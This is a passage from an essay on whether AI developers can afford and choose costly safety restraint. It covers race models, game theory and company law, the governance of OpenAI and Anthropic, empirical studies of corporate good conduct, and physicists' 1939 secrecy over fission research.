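*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews later attempts to work out when the argument holds. The economist Stephen Enke had already argued in 1951 that it applies only to firms in active competition, not to isolated monopolies. Market power is therefore one source of slack. A developer that earns 3 billion dollars a year from a product nobody else can make could give up 500 million a year and still be profitable.

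Even under competition, selection against restrained developers can be slow. Suppose two developers each start with 10 billion dollars of capital, earn 20 per cent a year on it and reinvest everything they keep. One gives up a quarter of its profit for safety, so its capital grows by 15 per cent a year while its rival's grows by 20. Its share of their combined capital falls from half to about 40 per cent after ten years and 30 per cent after twenty. But its capital keeps growing, and it has two decades in which to act on its principles.

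Owners can help a company that gives profits away survive for longer. Firms raise money from investors as well as from their own earnings. Investors who insist on the highest return will not fund such a company, but if others do, Blume and Easley note, its fate depends on how those investors fare. Blume and Easley have in mind investors with mistaken expectations, though the same reasoning applies to owners who knowingly accept a return of 15 per cent when they could have had 20. Such owners can support the company as long as their own money lasts. Selection still operates on the owners, because they grow richer more slowly than other investors.

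Selection can even favour caution over profit. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, whose work Blume and Easley describe, showed that maximising expected profits does not give a firm the best chance of long-run survival. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out spare cash to its owners, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Safety tests could similarly lower a developer's expected profits while improving its chance of survival. If each untested release carries a 2 per cent chance of an accident that destroys the developer, the developer has a 67 per cent chance of surviving twenty releases. If tests reduce the risk per release to 0.5 per cent, that figure rises to 90 per cent. After enough releases, developers that test their models may outnumber more profitable ones that do not, because prudence helped them survive.

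A technical lead is a less secure source of slack than a monopoly or a patient owner, because the developer uses up the lead by waiting. The lead also matters more if the prize for being first is so large that rivals get no later chance to compete. In the example of the two developers, giving up a quarter of each year's profit was affordable for decades, but in a race for one decisive invention a single delay could be enough to lose.

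### A race to build first

The best-known model of such a race comes from three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams trying to build the first transformative AI. The other variables are:

- *c*, a team's capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*;
- *s*, the safety level that the team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety;
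- *e*, the enmity between teams, from 0 if a team doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, because dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

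Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If a fully safe team cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of 0.01, so it loses 0.005. The gain and the loss balance, and both teams stay safe.

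With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the same cut loses a team 0.002 and still gains it 0.005. The teams keep cutting until the safety level reaches *µ*/(*en*), or 0.4, where winning is worth so little that a further cut would gain nothing. The chance of disaster has risen from zero to 60 per cent, although no team is naturally more reckless than before.

A team that takes complete precautions alone does little to reduce the risk here. If one of the five does so while the others stay at 0.4, its chance of winning falls from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, but the chance of disaster falls only from 60 to 58 per cent.

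What the teams know about each other also matters. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader has to worry only about the second team, and can choose a safety level of up to its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.6. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its own level to 0.3, which would make winning worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3, since the leader succeeds 60 per cent of the time and its success is worth 0.5 to the loser. The second team therefore gains nothing by lowering its safety level to catch up. If the leader chose 0.7, the second team could gain by overtaking.

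The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in every column of the table. Surprisingly, more information does too. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. A team that knows neither its own position nor its rivals' can only set its precautions for the average case.

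Neither pattern holds in every case. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. When skill and enmity both matter little, full information can be safer than private information.

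A team might have high enmity because it wants the profits or because it believes that its rival would misuse the technology. The danger is the same in both cases, so it does not depend on bad motives. This supports the realist's claim about selection but not the claim about motive. Motives still matter in this model, since teams that did not care who won would take complete precautions.

The most questionable figure in these examples is an enmity of 1, at which a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Anyone who thinks the disaster could be human extinction will usually consider it far worse than a rival's victory. In the model, this means a low enmity, which gives teams much less reason to cut corners.

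### When each side should copy the other

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, objects to how often the AI race is called a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected than that both did. Carlsmith thinks the AI race need not be like this, because a side may not want to rush if its rival is going slowly.

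In Carlsmith's example, two countries could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if you build it first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither of you rushes. Carlsmith does not put numbers on the outcomes in which humanity survives, so suppose that survival is worth 100 to you if you lead, 60 if your rival leads and 80 if you share power, and that extinction is worth nothing. Your rival sees the situation the same way from its side. If you both rush, you are equally likely to finish first.

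If both go slowly, you have a 90 per cent chance of something worth 80, which gives an expected value of 72. If you alone rush, you have a 50 per cent chance of something worth 100, for an expected value of 50. If your rival alone rushes, you have a 40 per cent chance of something worth 60, for an expected value of 24. If both rush, your expected value is the average of 50 and 24, or 37. The last row of the table changes one belief, so that each side puts the risk from its own system at only 10 per cent.

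| Your choice | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 72 | 24 |
| Rush, with your own risk at 50% | 50 | 37 |
| Rush, with your own risk at 10% | 90 | 57 |

With your own risk at 50 per cent, you should go slowly if your rival does and rush if it rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. It is stable for both sides to go slowly or for both to rush. With these values, going slowly is the better bet if you think your rival is more than 37 per cent likely to do the same. Carlsmith stresses that pessimism can therefore be self-fulfilling. If each government tells the public that the other will certainly rush, each gives the other a reason to rush.

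If your own risk is 10 per cent, rushing is better whatever your rival does, yet you would both prefer the 72 you each get if neither rushes to the 57 you each get if both do. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when each side's estimate of its own risk falls below 28 per cent, so two developers that agree about the value of every outcome may be playing different games because one trusts its own engineers more. That trust has the same effect when it is misplaced, and competition gives companies strong reasons to be overconfident.

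The choice between rushing and going slowly also depends on how much winning the race is worth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should win and then bargain from strength. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war first, and an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. If such dangers reduce the value of leading from 100 to 70, rushing alone is worth only 63, even to a side that puts its own risk at 10 per cent. Going slowly with a slow rival is still worth 72, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt again.

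Different assumptions make the outcome more or less hopeful. Carlsmith notes that if both sides rush, the second system may add to the risk. Suppose that both systems get built, that humanity survives only if neither fails, and that the failures are independent. Survival then has a probability of 50 per cent times 40 per cent, or 20 per cent, and is worth 80 on average, so rushing against a rushing rival yields 16. Going slowly would yield 24, and a purely selfish player should go slowly whatever its rival does. By contrast, a player that does not believe in the danger at all may rush regardless, and may not want an agreement under which everyone slows down.

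### A selfish moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out more generally when a self-interested state should stop. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. But the mathematics is simple enough to check.

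In the model, two states each choose between racing and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing removes this danger but slows the state down. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1. The model also includes the gap in capability between the states and technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is high, capability and speed have less effect on who wins.

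Suppose that the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If one breaks the pause, its chance rises to 82 per cent. When *C* is below 1.6, breaking the pause is worth the risk and both states race. Above 1.6, a state that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too. Above 8.9, it does better by pausing even if its rival races. Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt like Carlsmith's. Roussel and colleagues call this world Trust, the one below it Preemption, and the one above it Safe Harmony.

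| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause is stable above | Pausing against a racer pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 2.2 |

A pause is easier to justify when the prize is smaller or uncertainty is greater. Uncertainty especially affects the second threshold, because a state gives up less by pausing when speed has less influence on the outcome.

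The fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, *C* is 2, and the first row's other assumptions hold. The leader does best by pausing, even though the laggard races and the leader's chance of winning falls to 62 per cent. The laggard races because this raises its own chance from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader would look noble to an observer and the laggard unscrupulous, though both are following their interests and fear the catastrophe equally.

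The model's result depends on *C*, and Roussel and colleagues do not estimate its value for any real government. They argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so government policy has been less consistent than their list suggests. They accept that competition still dominates. Their model treats the race as a single decision by two unified states, and they expect that more players would make a pause harder.

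Applying the model to companies raises a difficulty that is smaller for states. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains that an uncontrolled superintelligence, unlike a missile, threatens its maker as much as its maker's enemy. But a company, considered only as a business, has a limited amount to lose. Suppose a developer would be worth 2.5 trillion dollars if it won and 500 billion if a rival won. Winning gains it 2 trillion and a catastrophe costs it 500 billion, so its *C* is 0.25. This is far below 1.6, so a company that cared only about its market value would race. But its directors and staff would lose their lives as well as their shares, so *C* may be enormous for each of them. A group agent can therefore be more reckless than its members, as Niebuhr feared, unless its procedures take their interest in staying alive into account.

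### Restraint that costs something

*The Selfish Moratorium* appeals to self-interest rather than morality, and argues that once the danger is great enough, a moratorium "ceases to be a sacrifice". This helps anyone who wants a moratorium, but it means that restraint is not evidence of character. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, a side that goes slowly with a slow rival gets 72 instead of 50, so a wholly selfish developer and a wholly conscientious one would both wait. An observer who sees only the delay cannot tell which kind of developer it is.

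Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a developer can hold back alone. Burning a lead means spending a head start on safety work without falling behind. Dropping out means slowing or stopping even though rivals will then move ahead. A developer four months ahead can spend two months on tests and still be first, but one that is only a month ahead would fall behind by doing the same.

Developers often serve their own interests by giving up some of their lead to make a system safer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader does this for its own benefit, because a safer system is also more likely to win it the prize. The developer may lose many sales, but it keeps its position and may avoid an accident that would have cost it more. Such restraint shows a moral motive only if the developer gives up more of its lead, or more money, than its own interests justify.

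Leads also run out. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years if the leader stopped completely. The estimate ranges from five to fourteen months, so catching up could take between 17 and 47 months. Progress might slow during a pause, because rivals would have less to copy and there would be fewer experiments, but it might also speed up if AI systems do research.

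A developer loses by showing restraint when its rival will not reciprocate and the danger is too small to make stopping the selfish choice. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, dropping out against a rival that rushes yields 24 instead of 37, a loss of 13. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that shows restraint loses 18 even if the rival goes slowly, and 33 if it rushes. The realist's claim about motive cannot explain a developer that knowingly accepts one of these losses with no gain in reputation or later favour to make up for it. Such a developer also needs enough slack to survive the loss. A monopoly or a patient owner can provide that slack without making the developer any more conscientious.

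A developer can make a sacrifice that benefits nobody else. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 55 per cent when a developer and its rival both rush and each is equally likely to finish first. If the developer drops out and the rival carries on, the chance rises to 60 per cent. The developer would have made a real sacrifice and, by its own estimate, left everyone in greater danger. It therefore needs some further reason to think that dropping out is right, such as a belief that its rival is at least as careful, or a refusal to cause a catastrophe itself even if somebody else will.

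## What company law permits and what studies of firms find

American case law gives some support to the common claim that directors must make as much money as they can for a company's owners, but courts enforce this duty much less than people suppose. If the claim were true, a developer that knowingly gave up 500 million dollars to protect strangers would be breaking the law, and the realist could point to that instead of arguing about motives.

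### What the courts have decided

The most cited case is Dodge v. Ford, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. In 1916 Henry Ford, who owned 58 per cent of the Ford Motor Company, announced that it would stop paying special dividends, although it had a surplus of about 112 million dollars. He wanted to build a large new plant and cut the price of a car from 440 to 360 dollars. He said he hoped to employ more people and spread the benefits of industry as widely as possible. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10 per cent, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. It said directors may build a hospital for the company's workers, but may not run the company on a general plan to benefit mankind at other people's expense. The court ordered the company to pay about 19 million dollars in dividends.

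The judges let Ford build the plant because they did not consider themselves business experts. More than half the dividend went to Ford himself. The Dodge brothers had started a rival car company, and Ford may have wanted to keep cash from them. He could have defended his plan by saying that cheaper cars sell in larger numbers. His talk of helping the public probably hurt him in court, whether or not he meant it.

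Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, has a more recent case. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), the two men who controlled the classified-advertising site craigslist had tried to preserve its culture of mostly free listings by adopting a "poison pill", a plan that would have diluted eBay's 28 per cent stake if eBay bought more shares. The judge struck the plan down. He held that directors who choose a for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders, and cannot defend a policy that openly aims at something else. But eBay had not asked him to make craigslist charge for more listings, and he did not do so.

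The Chicago Cubs' refusal to hold night games is a closer parallel to a developer's restraint. In the mid-1960s, the other 19 major-league baseball teams all played home games at night, but the Cubs had never installed lights. A minority stockholder sued, claiming that night games would draw bigger crowds and that the team's president, Philip Wrigley, refused them because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeal court dismissed the case in 1968. The judges themselves suggested a business reason for the refusal, that a declining neighbourhood might eventually keep spectators away.

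Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A stockholder has to rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the directors stood to gain personally. The board of an ordinary company could therefore almost certainly delay a model for two months by citing lawsuits, accidents or customers' trust. It would be at legal risk only if its minutes recorded that the delay would cost the owners 500 million dollars and bring them nothing. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think that managers of ordinary companies can get away with giving up profit if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional.

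The rule gives conscientious directors a reason to present moral decisions as serving the company's interests. This is the reverse of what Niebuhr warned about, which was nations using moral language to hide their interests. A board paper that justifies a delay by the company's reputation is therefore weak evidence that reputation was the real reason.

Stockholders bring these claims, usually on the company's behalf. In those suits, any damages go to the company, and the stockholders must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be pointless. Many charters also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness alone. A dissatisfied majority can more simply vote the directors out or sell the company to somebody who will. When a board sells control for cash, Delaware courts expect it to get the best price it reasonably can, so directors then have little room for generosity.

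### Companies with a public purpose

Since 2013 Delaware has also offered the public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. Fried and Reiter point out that directors have no guidance from the statute or the courts on how to balance these when they conflict. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve of their decision.

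A developer with this form could write down its real reason for waiting. It could also consider the danger and still release the model at once, because the statute does not fix how much weight directors must give to strangers' interests. The directors' legal duty is like an imperfect duty in that it leaves them a good deal of choice. But a court can check only whether they considered the public, not whether they cared about it.

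The public cannot enforce the duty. Under the statute, directors owe outsiders nothing on account of the public benefit, and only stockholders who own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth 2 million dollars if that is less, can sue over the balance. Anthropic priced its shares at 83 dollars when it listed in November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so at that price an investor would need about 24,100 shares to sue. Investors could use this right whether they think the company is too reckless or too cautious.

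A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes a "social business judgment standard". Courts already examine whether a board took its job seriously when it sold a company, and they could examine its decisions about AI in the same way. This would make careless AI releases riskier for directors, but a board that followed a careful process could still decide to release a system.

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in 2015, without endorsing the rule, that Delaware law requires directors to treat stockholders' welfare as their only end, however much discretion they have in pursuing it. *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test* (Strine, 2025), a conference lecture, argues that directors of all companies should have a duty to workers, consumers, communities, the environment and society as well as stockholders. Strine says this must be a "shall" duty, which would require directors to consider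 these interests rather than merely permit them to.

Strine doubts that such a duty would be enough, because stockholders hold most of the power over board elections. Executives who want to behave well face competitors who are willing to put others at risk, and stockholders demand that they keep up. He thinks their resolve "inevitably erodes" without legal limits. This is a version of the selection argument in which stockholders put pressure on executives before any company goes bankrupt. His evidence is the history of industries that regulated themselves badly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and opioids. These examples show that self-regulation often fails, but not that it inevitably does, since he picked industries whose failures became notorious.

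Strine would like employees to elect some directors, or at least a board committee to be responsible for how the company treats its workforce. He would also require companies to track and report the harm their products do, whether or not they sell shares to the public. He treats ignorance as a breach of duty in itself, so a developer could not excuse a harmful release by saying that it had not looked for the danger.

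### Who could stop a release

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are public benefit corporations. Each has tried to limit stockholders' power by giving control of the board to someone else.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a release? | Executives, the board, or the foundation's safety committee | Executives or the board |
| Who chooses the directors? | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders can decide the rest |
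| Can outside investors remove directors? | A few at a time | Not against the founders and the trust |
| Does the controlling body profit from sales? | The foundation does | The trust does not, but the founders do |

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Since October 2025 its business has been a company called OpenAI Group, which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls. According to Fried and Reiter, the company's charter is much stricter than the statute. On matters of safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests, and investors cannot hold them liable for obeying this rule. In the invented case, OpenAI's directors would not be allowed to weigh the 500 million dollars against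 the two months of tests.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair must be a foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California required these terms before accepting the restructuring, and they can in principle intervene if the foundation neglects its mission. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will or the means to do this well. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried to hold it to account in court, but a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

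Investors can do little to remove cautious directors. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the foundation may dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months, but the foundation, whose directors choose their own successors, then picks the replacements. At the time of the restructuring, Microsoft owned 27 per cent of the company, the foundation 26 per cent, and other investors and staff the remaining 47 per cent. If votes were proportional to shares, Microsoft held more than a third of the votes outside the foundation and could alone have blocked any dismissal by the investors.

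However, the foundation has money at stake. If a delay lowered the company's value by 10 billion dollars, the foundation, which holds 26 per cent, would have 2.6 billion less for its charitable work. The foundation's directors decide how it spends its money, and all but one of them also sat on the company's board after the restructuring. They could sincerely believe that a prompt release serves humanity because it pays for medical research, and an observer could not easily tell this belief from a desire for profit.

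Anthropic says the public benefit form lets directors balance public interests against profit but does not make them accountable to the public, so it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and the trustees choose new members in consultation with Anthropic. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

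The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It can elect and remove four of the seven directors, and a majority of the board can dismiss a chief executive or halt a release. The trust therefore has to keep its seats filled. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the four was vacant in early October 2026, and the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie. If the board had then split three to three over a release, Dario Amodei would have made the decision.

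The trust's agreement is not public, and the rules for overruling the trust have changed. In the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without its consent. Fried and Reiter called this power a kill switch. They expected it to deter the trust's directors from any sacrifice that most investors strongly opposed, but doubted that investors would use it when humanity was plainly in danger.

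Before it went public, Anthropic gave its seven co-founders a single special share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Public investors therefore cannot outvote the founders or the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, restraint at Anthropic depends less on the trustees than on people who work there and own shares.

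The founders are wealthy, but other shareholders would bear most of the cost of a delay. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares, a little under 2 per cent of the company. If a delay lowered the company's value by 10 billion dollars, each founder would lose just under 200 million, and shareholders other than the founders would bear nearly nine-tenths of the loss. The founders can therefore be generous with other people's money, the kind of generosity Friedman complained about. But investors bought their shares after the prospectus had warned them that the company might delay or abandon profitable opportunities, so they have at least agreed to some losses.

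The founders' control is meant to end one day. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the special share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share lapses. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt by investors to replace them.

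Contracts may limit Anthropic's restraint more than company law does. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $16.96 billion of revenue, and The Tech Portal puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion at the end of September. Leaving aside running costs, it could lose two months' revenue, about $11.3 billion, and still have more than nine-tenths of that cash. But it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. It could easily afford a short delay, but a pause of several years would leave it with enormous bills for computers it was not using to earn money.

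### Directors who overruled investors

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have taken money from profit-seeking investors and let self-appointed guardians override those investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit. They are the two AI developers and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could protect the brand's "social mission", while Unilever ran the finances. The two sides settled their conflicts in private for about two decades. In July 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

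OpenAI's board had a similar experience in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither investors nor employees had the legal power to remove the directors. But about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Their threat forced out all but one of the remaining directors, and Altman was back within five days. Several researchers with a reputation for caution later left to start competing companies.

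Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians hurt or endangered investors and also set back their own mission. They expect few companies to adopt fully independent guardians again, and they doubt that OpenAI's present directors will risk a similar confrontation soon. Their study is the most detailed recent one of such arrangements, but it covers only three companies, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. It also gives little weight to successes the public never sees, such as a board quietly persuading executives to delay a product. Ben & Jerry's may have had many such successes in its first twenty years.

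The study does not establish why the directors acted. Fried and Reiter allow that OpenAI's board may have acted out of dislike for Altman, and that the ice-cream company's board may have been pursuing its members' politics. The study does help to rule out the explanation that the directors were following the owners' wishes, because the owners objected strongly in both cases. That leaves conscience, personal motives or a mistaken view of what would help the company.

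### Does good conduct pay?

*Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?* (2009), by Joshua Margolis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and James Walsh, combines 251 studies of whether companies that behave better also make more money. The average correlation was 0.13, or 0.11 when larger samples counted for more, on a scale where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.13 means that about 54 of every 100 companies with above-average conduct also have above-average profits, compared with 50 if conduct and profits were unrelated.

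The result fits poorly with both the claim that good conduct ruins companies and the claim that it makes them rich. It is also little help in judging motive, since a correlation of this size could arise because good conduct brings in a few extra customers, or because profitable companies can afford to be good. Even a company that cared only about money would do some good works, stopping when the next one no longer paid for itself. A conscientious company would go further, but an average over many companies and many kinds of conduct does not show where any of them stopped.

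It was clearer that companies suffered financially when the public learned of their misdeeds. A selfish developer therefore has a better reason to avoid a scandal than to do good publicly, and might delay releasing a model solely to avoid one.

Caroline Flammer (2015) came closer to an experiment by studying shareholder proposals on social responsibility that narrowly passed or narrowly failed. A company where 50.5 per cent of the votes favour a proposal is probably much like one where 49.5 per cent do, so which proposals pass is almost random. Share prices rose by about 1.8 per cent more where the proposal passed. Shareholders had asked for these measures and investors apparently expected them to be good for business, so the finding is consistent with long-run self-interest. It is not evidence about what happens when a board gives up money that it has no prospect of recovering.

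### Whose generosity is it?

Friedman complained that managers do good at the owners' expense. Ing-Haw Cheng, Harrison Hong and Kelly Shue tested this in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?* (2013), using the 2003 cut in American dividend taxes. If a company spends a million dollars on a good cause instead of paying it out as a dividend, a manager who owns 5 per cent of the company forgoes 50,000 dollars before tax. She would have kept 32,500 dollars of that at the old tax rate of 35 per cent, and 42,500 at the new rate of 15 per cent. The tax cut therefore made the company's spending on the good cause about 31 per cent more expensive for her, although the cost to the company did not change.

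When managers gained a larger personal stake in profits, ratings of good conduct fell most at companies whose managers owned moderate stakes. The change barely affected managers with tiny stakes, and those with very large ones had presumably already been spending the money much as an owner would. The fall suggests that managers had not been doing good only where it raised profits, since a larger stake in those profits would then have given them no reason to do less. Cheng and colleagues also compared companies where shareholders narrowly passed or narrowly rejected proposals to strengthen their control over managers. Good conduct grew more slowly afterwards at the companies where the proposals passed.

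This study is the best evidence here against the claim that companies do good only when it pays the owners. But it also supports the view that managers use company money to win praise and feel good about themselves. The study cannot distinguish that motive from conscience, because sincere donors also give less to charity when giving becomes more expensive. The ratings also do not distinguish a manager who supports the opera from one who refuses to sell something dangerous.

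Sometimes a company's owners want it to give up money. Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets (2021) studied a Dutch pension fund that let its members vote on whether it should press companies harder to pursue social and environmental goals, and promised to act on the result. About two-thirds were in favour, including many who expected it to lower their returns. Their votes look like evidence of a moral motive, though a member who stands to lose little money may vote this way just to feel generous. The motive also belongs to the members rather than the fund. A fund that carries out their wishes is obeying its owners, and a selfish fund manager who wanted to keep her job would do the same.

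These results matter when judging a developer's board that delays a model and says its shareholders support the delay. Executives may be spending shareholders' money without their support, or doing what the shareholders would have chosen. To find out, someone would have to tell the shareholders what the delay would cost and ask whether they support it before it begins.

### Three years at a football club

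Interviews can reveal more about people's reasons than share prices can. *Exploring and Expanding Supererogatory Acts* draws on three years of research at Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club known for its environmental policies, including 61 interviews and three focus groups with people inside and outside the club. Most earlier work on companies that go beyond duty, including the cases of Tencati and colleagues, had relied on press reports of single acts by large firms. This study instead covers many acts by one organisation over time.

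They looked for the six kinds of supererogatory act that Heyd listed in 1982: moral heroism, beneficence, volunteering, favours, forgiveness and forbearance. They report examples of all six and propose a seventh, sharing. Forbearance is closest to restraint, since it means not using a right. A developer that could lawfully release a model but held it back would be forbearing, provided it had no duty to wait.

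Following an organisation for three years makes it easier to see whether it keeps up its good conduct or only advertises it. But the researchers chose the club because others had already honoured it for this work, and they had no ordinary club to compare it with. People interviewed about their own good deeds also have reasons to flatter themselves. The club's best-known owner, Dale Vince, founded a green energy company, so the club's vegan food and solar panels could express his convictions, promote his other business or both. The study describes well what the club did and how people there understood it, but it cannot show that the club would have done the same under an owner who did not care.

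### How people judge a company's mind

In experiments reported in *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2015), Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier held an act constant and changed only who performed it. They found that people see companies as able to plan and intend but hardly able to feel. People grew angry at a company that did wrong, but had little sympathy for one that was wronged. This resembles Erskine's view that organisations are moral agents but not moral patients, and it supports Leffler's claim that few people think a company can suffer an injustice for its own sake.

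These findings show how people judge companies, but not whether a company has motives of its own. Morrison and colleagues, however, made it a condition of moral agency that people can resent the company itself, and the experiments indicate that people can.

Knobe's results also matter to realists who think developers show restraint to protect their reputations. In his experiment, 82 per cent of people said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally. If people judge companies the same way, concern for reputation explains why a selfish developer would avoid a disaster that outsiders could trace to it. It is a much weaker explanation of why such a developer would give up a product whose dangers nobody else had noticed.

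## Earlier cases of withheld technology

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who was unemployed, began trying to stop other physicists from publishing research whose danger few of them took seriously. Concern for his reputation is an unlikely motive, because his efforts irritated colleagues whose good opinion he needed. Letters, minutes and later conduct can show what people like him gave up and what else they hoped to gain. In the four cases below, those who decided to hold back were individual physicists, a government's scientific advisers, a profession and three companies.

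### Fission papers, 1939 and 1940

Szilard had wondered since 1933 whether particles released by one atomic nucleus could break up the next, causing a nuclear chain reaction. When news of uranium fission reached New York, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs the dispute from private papers and interviews. Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

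By the middle of March, Columbia and a Paris team led by Frédéric Joliot had each found that fission releases neutrons. A chain reaction could sustain itself only if there were enough of them, and nobody had yet published the number. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back Columbia's papers. Szilard's friends then won the support of a group in Washington and of leading British physicists, and Niels Bohr agreed to go along. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them.

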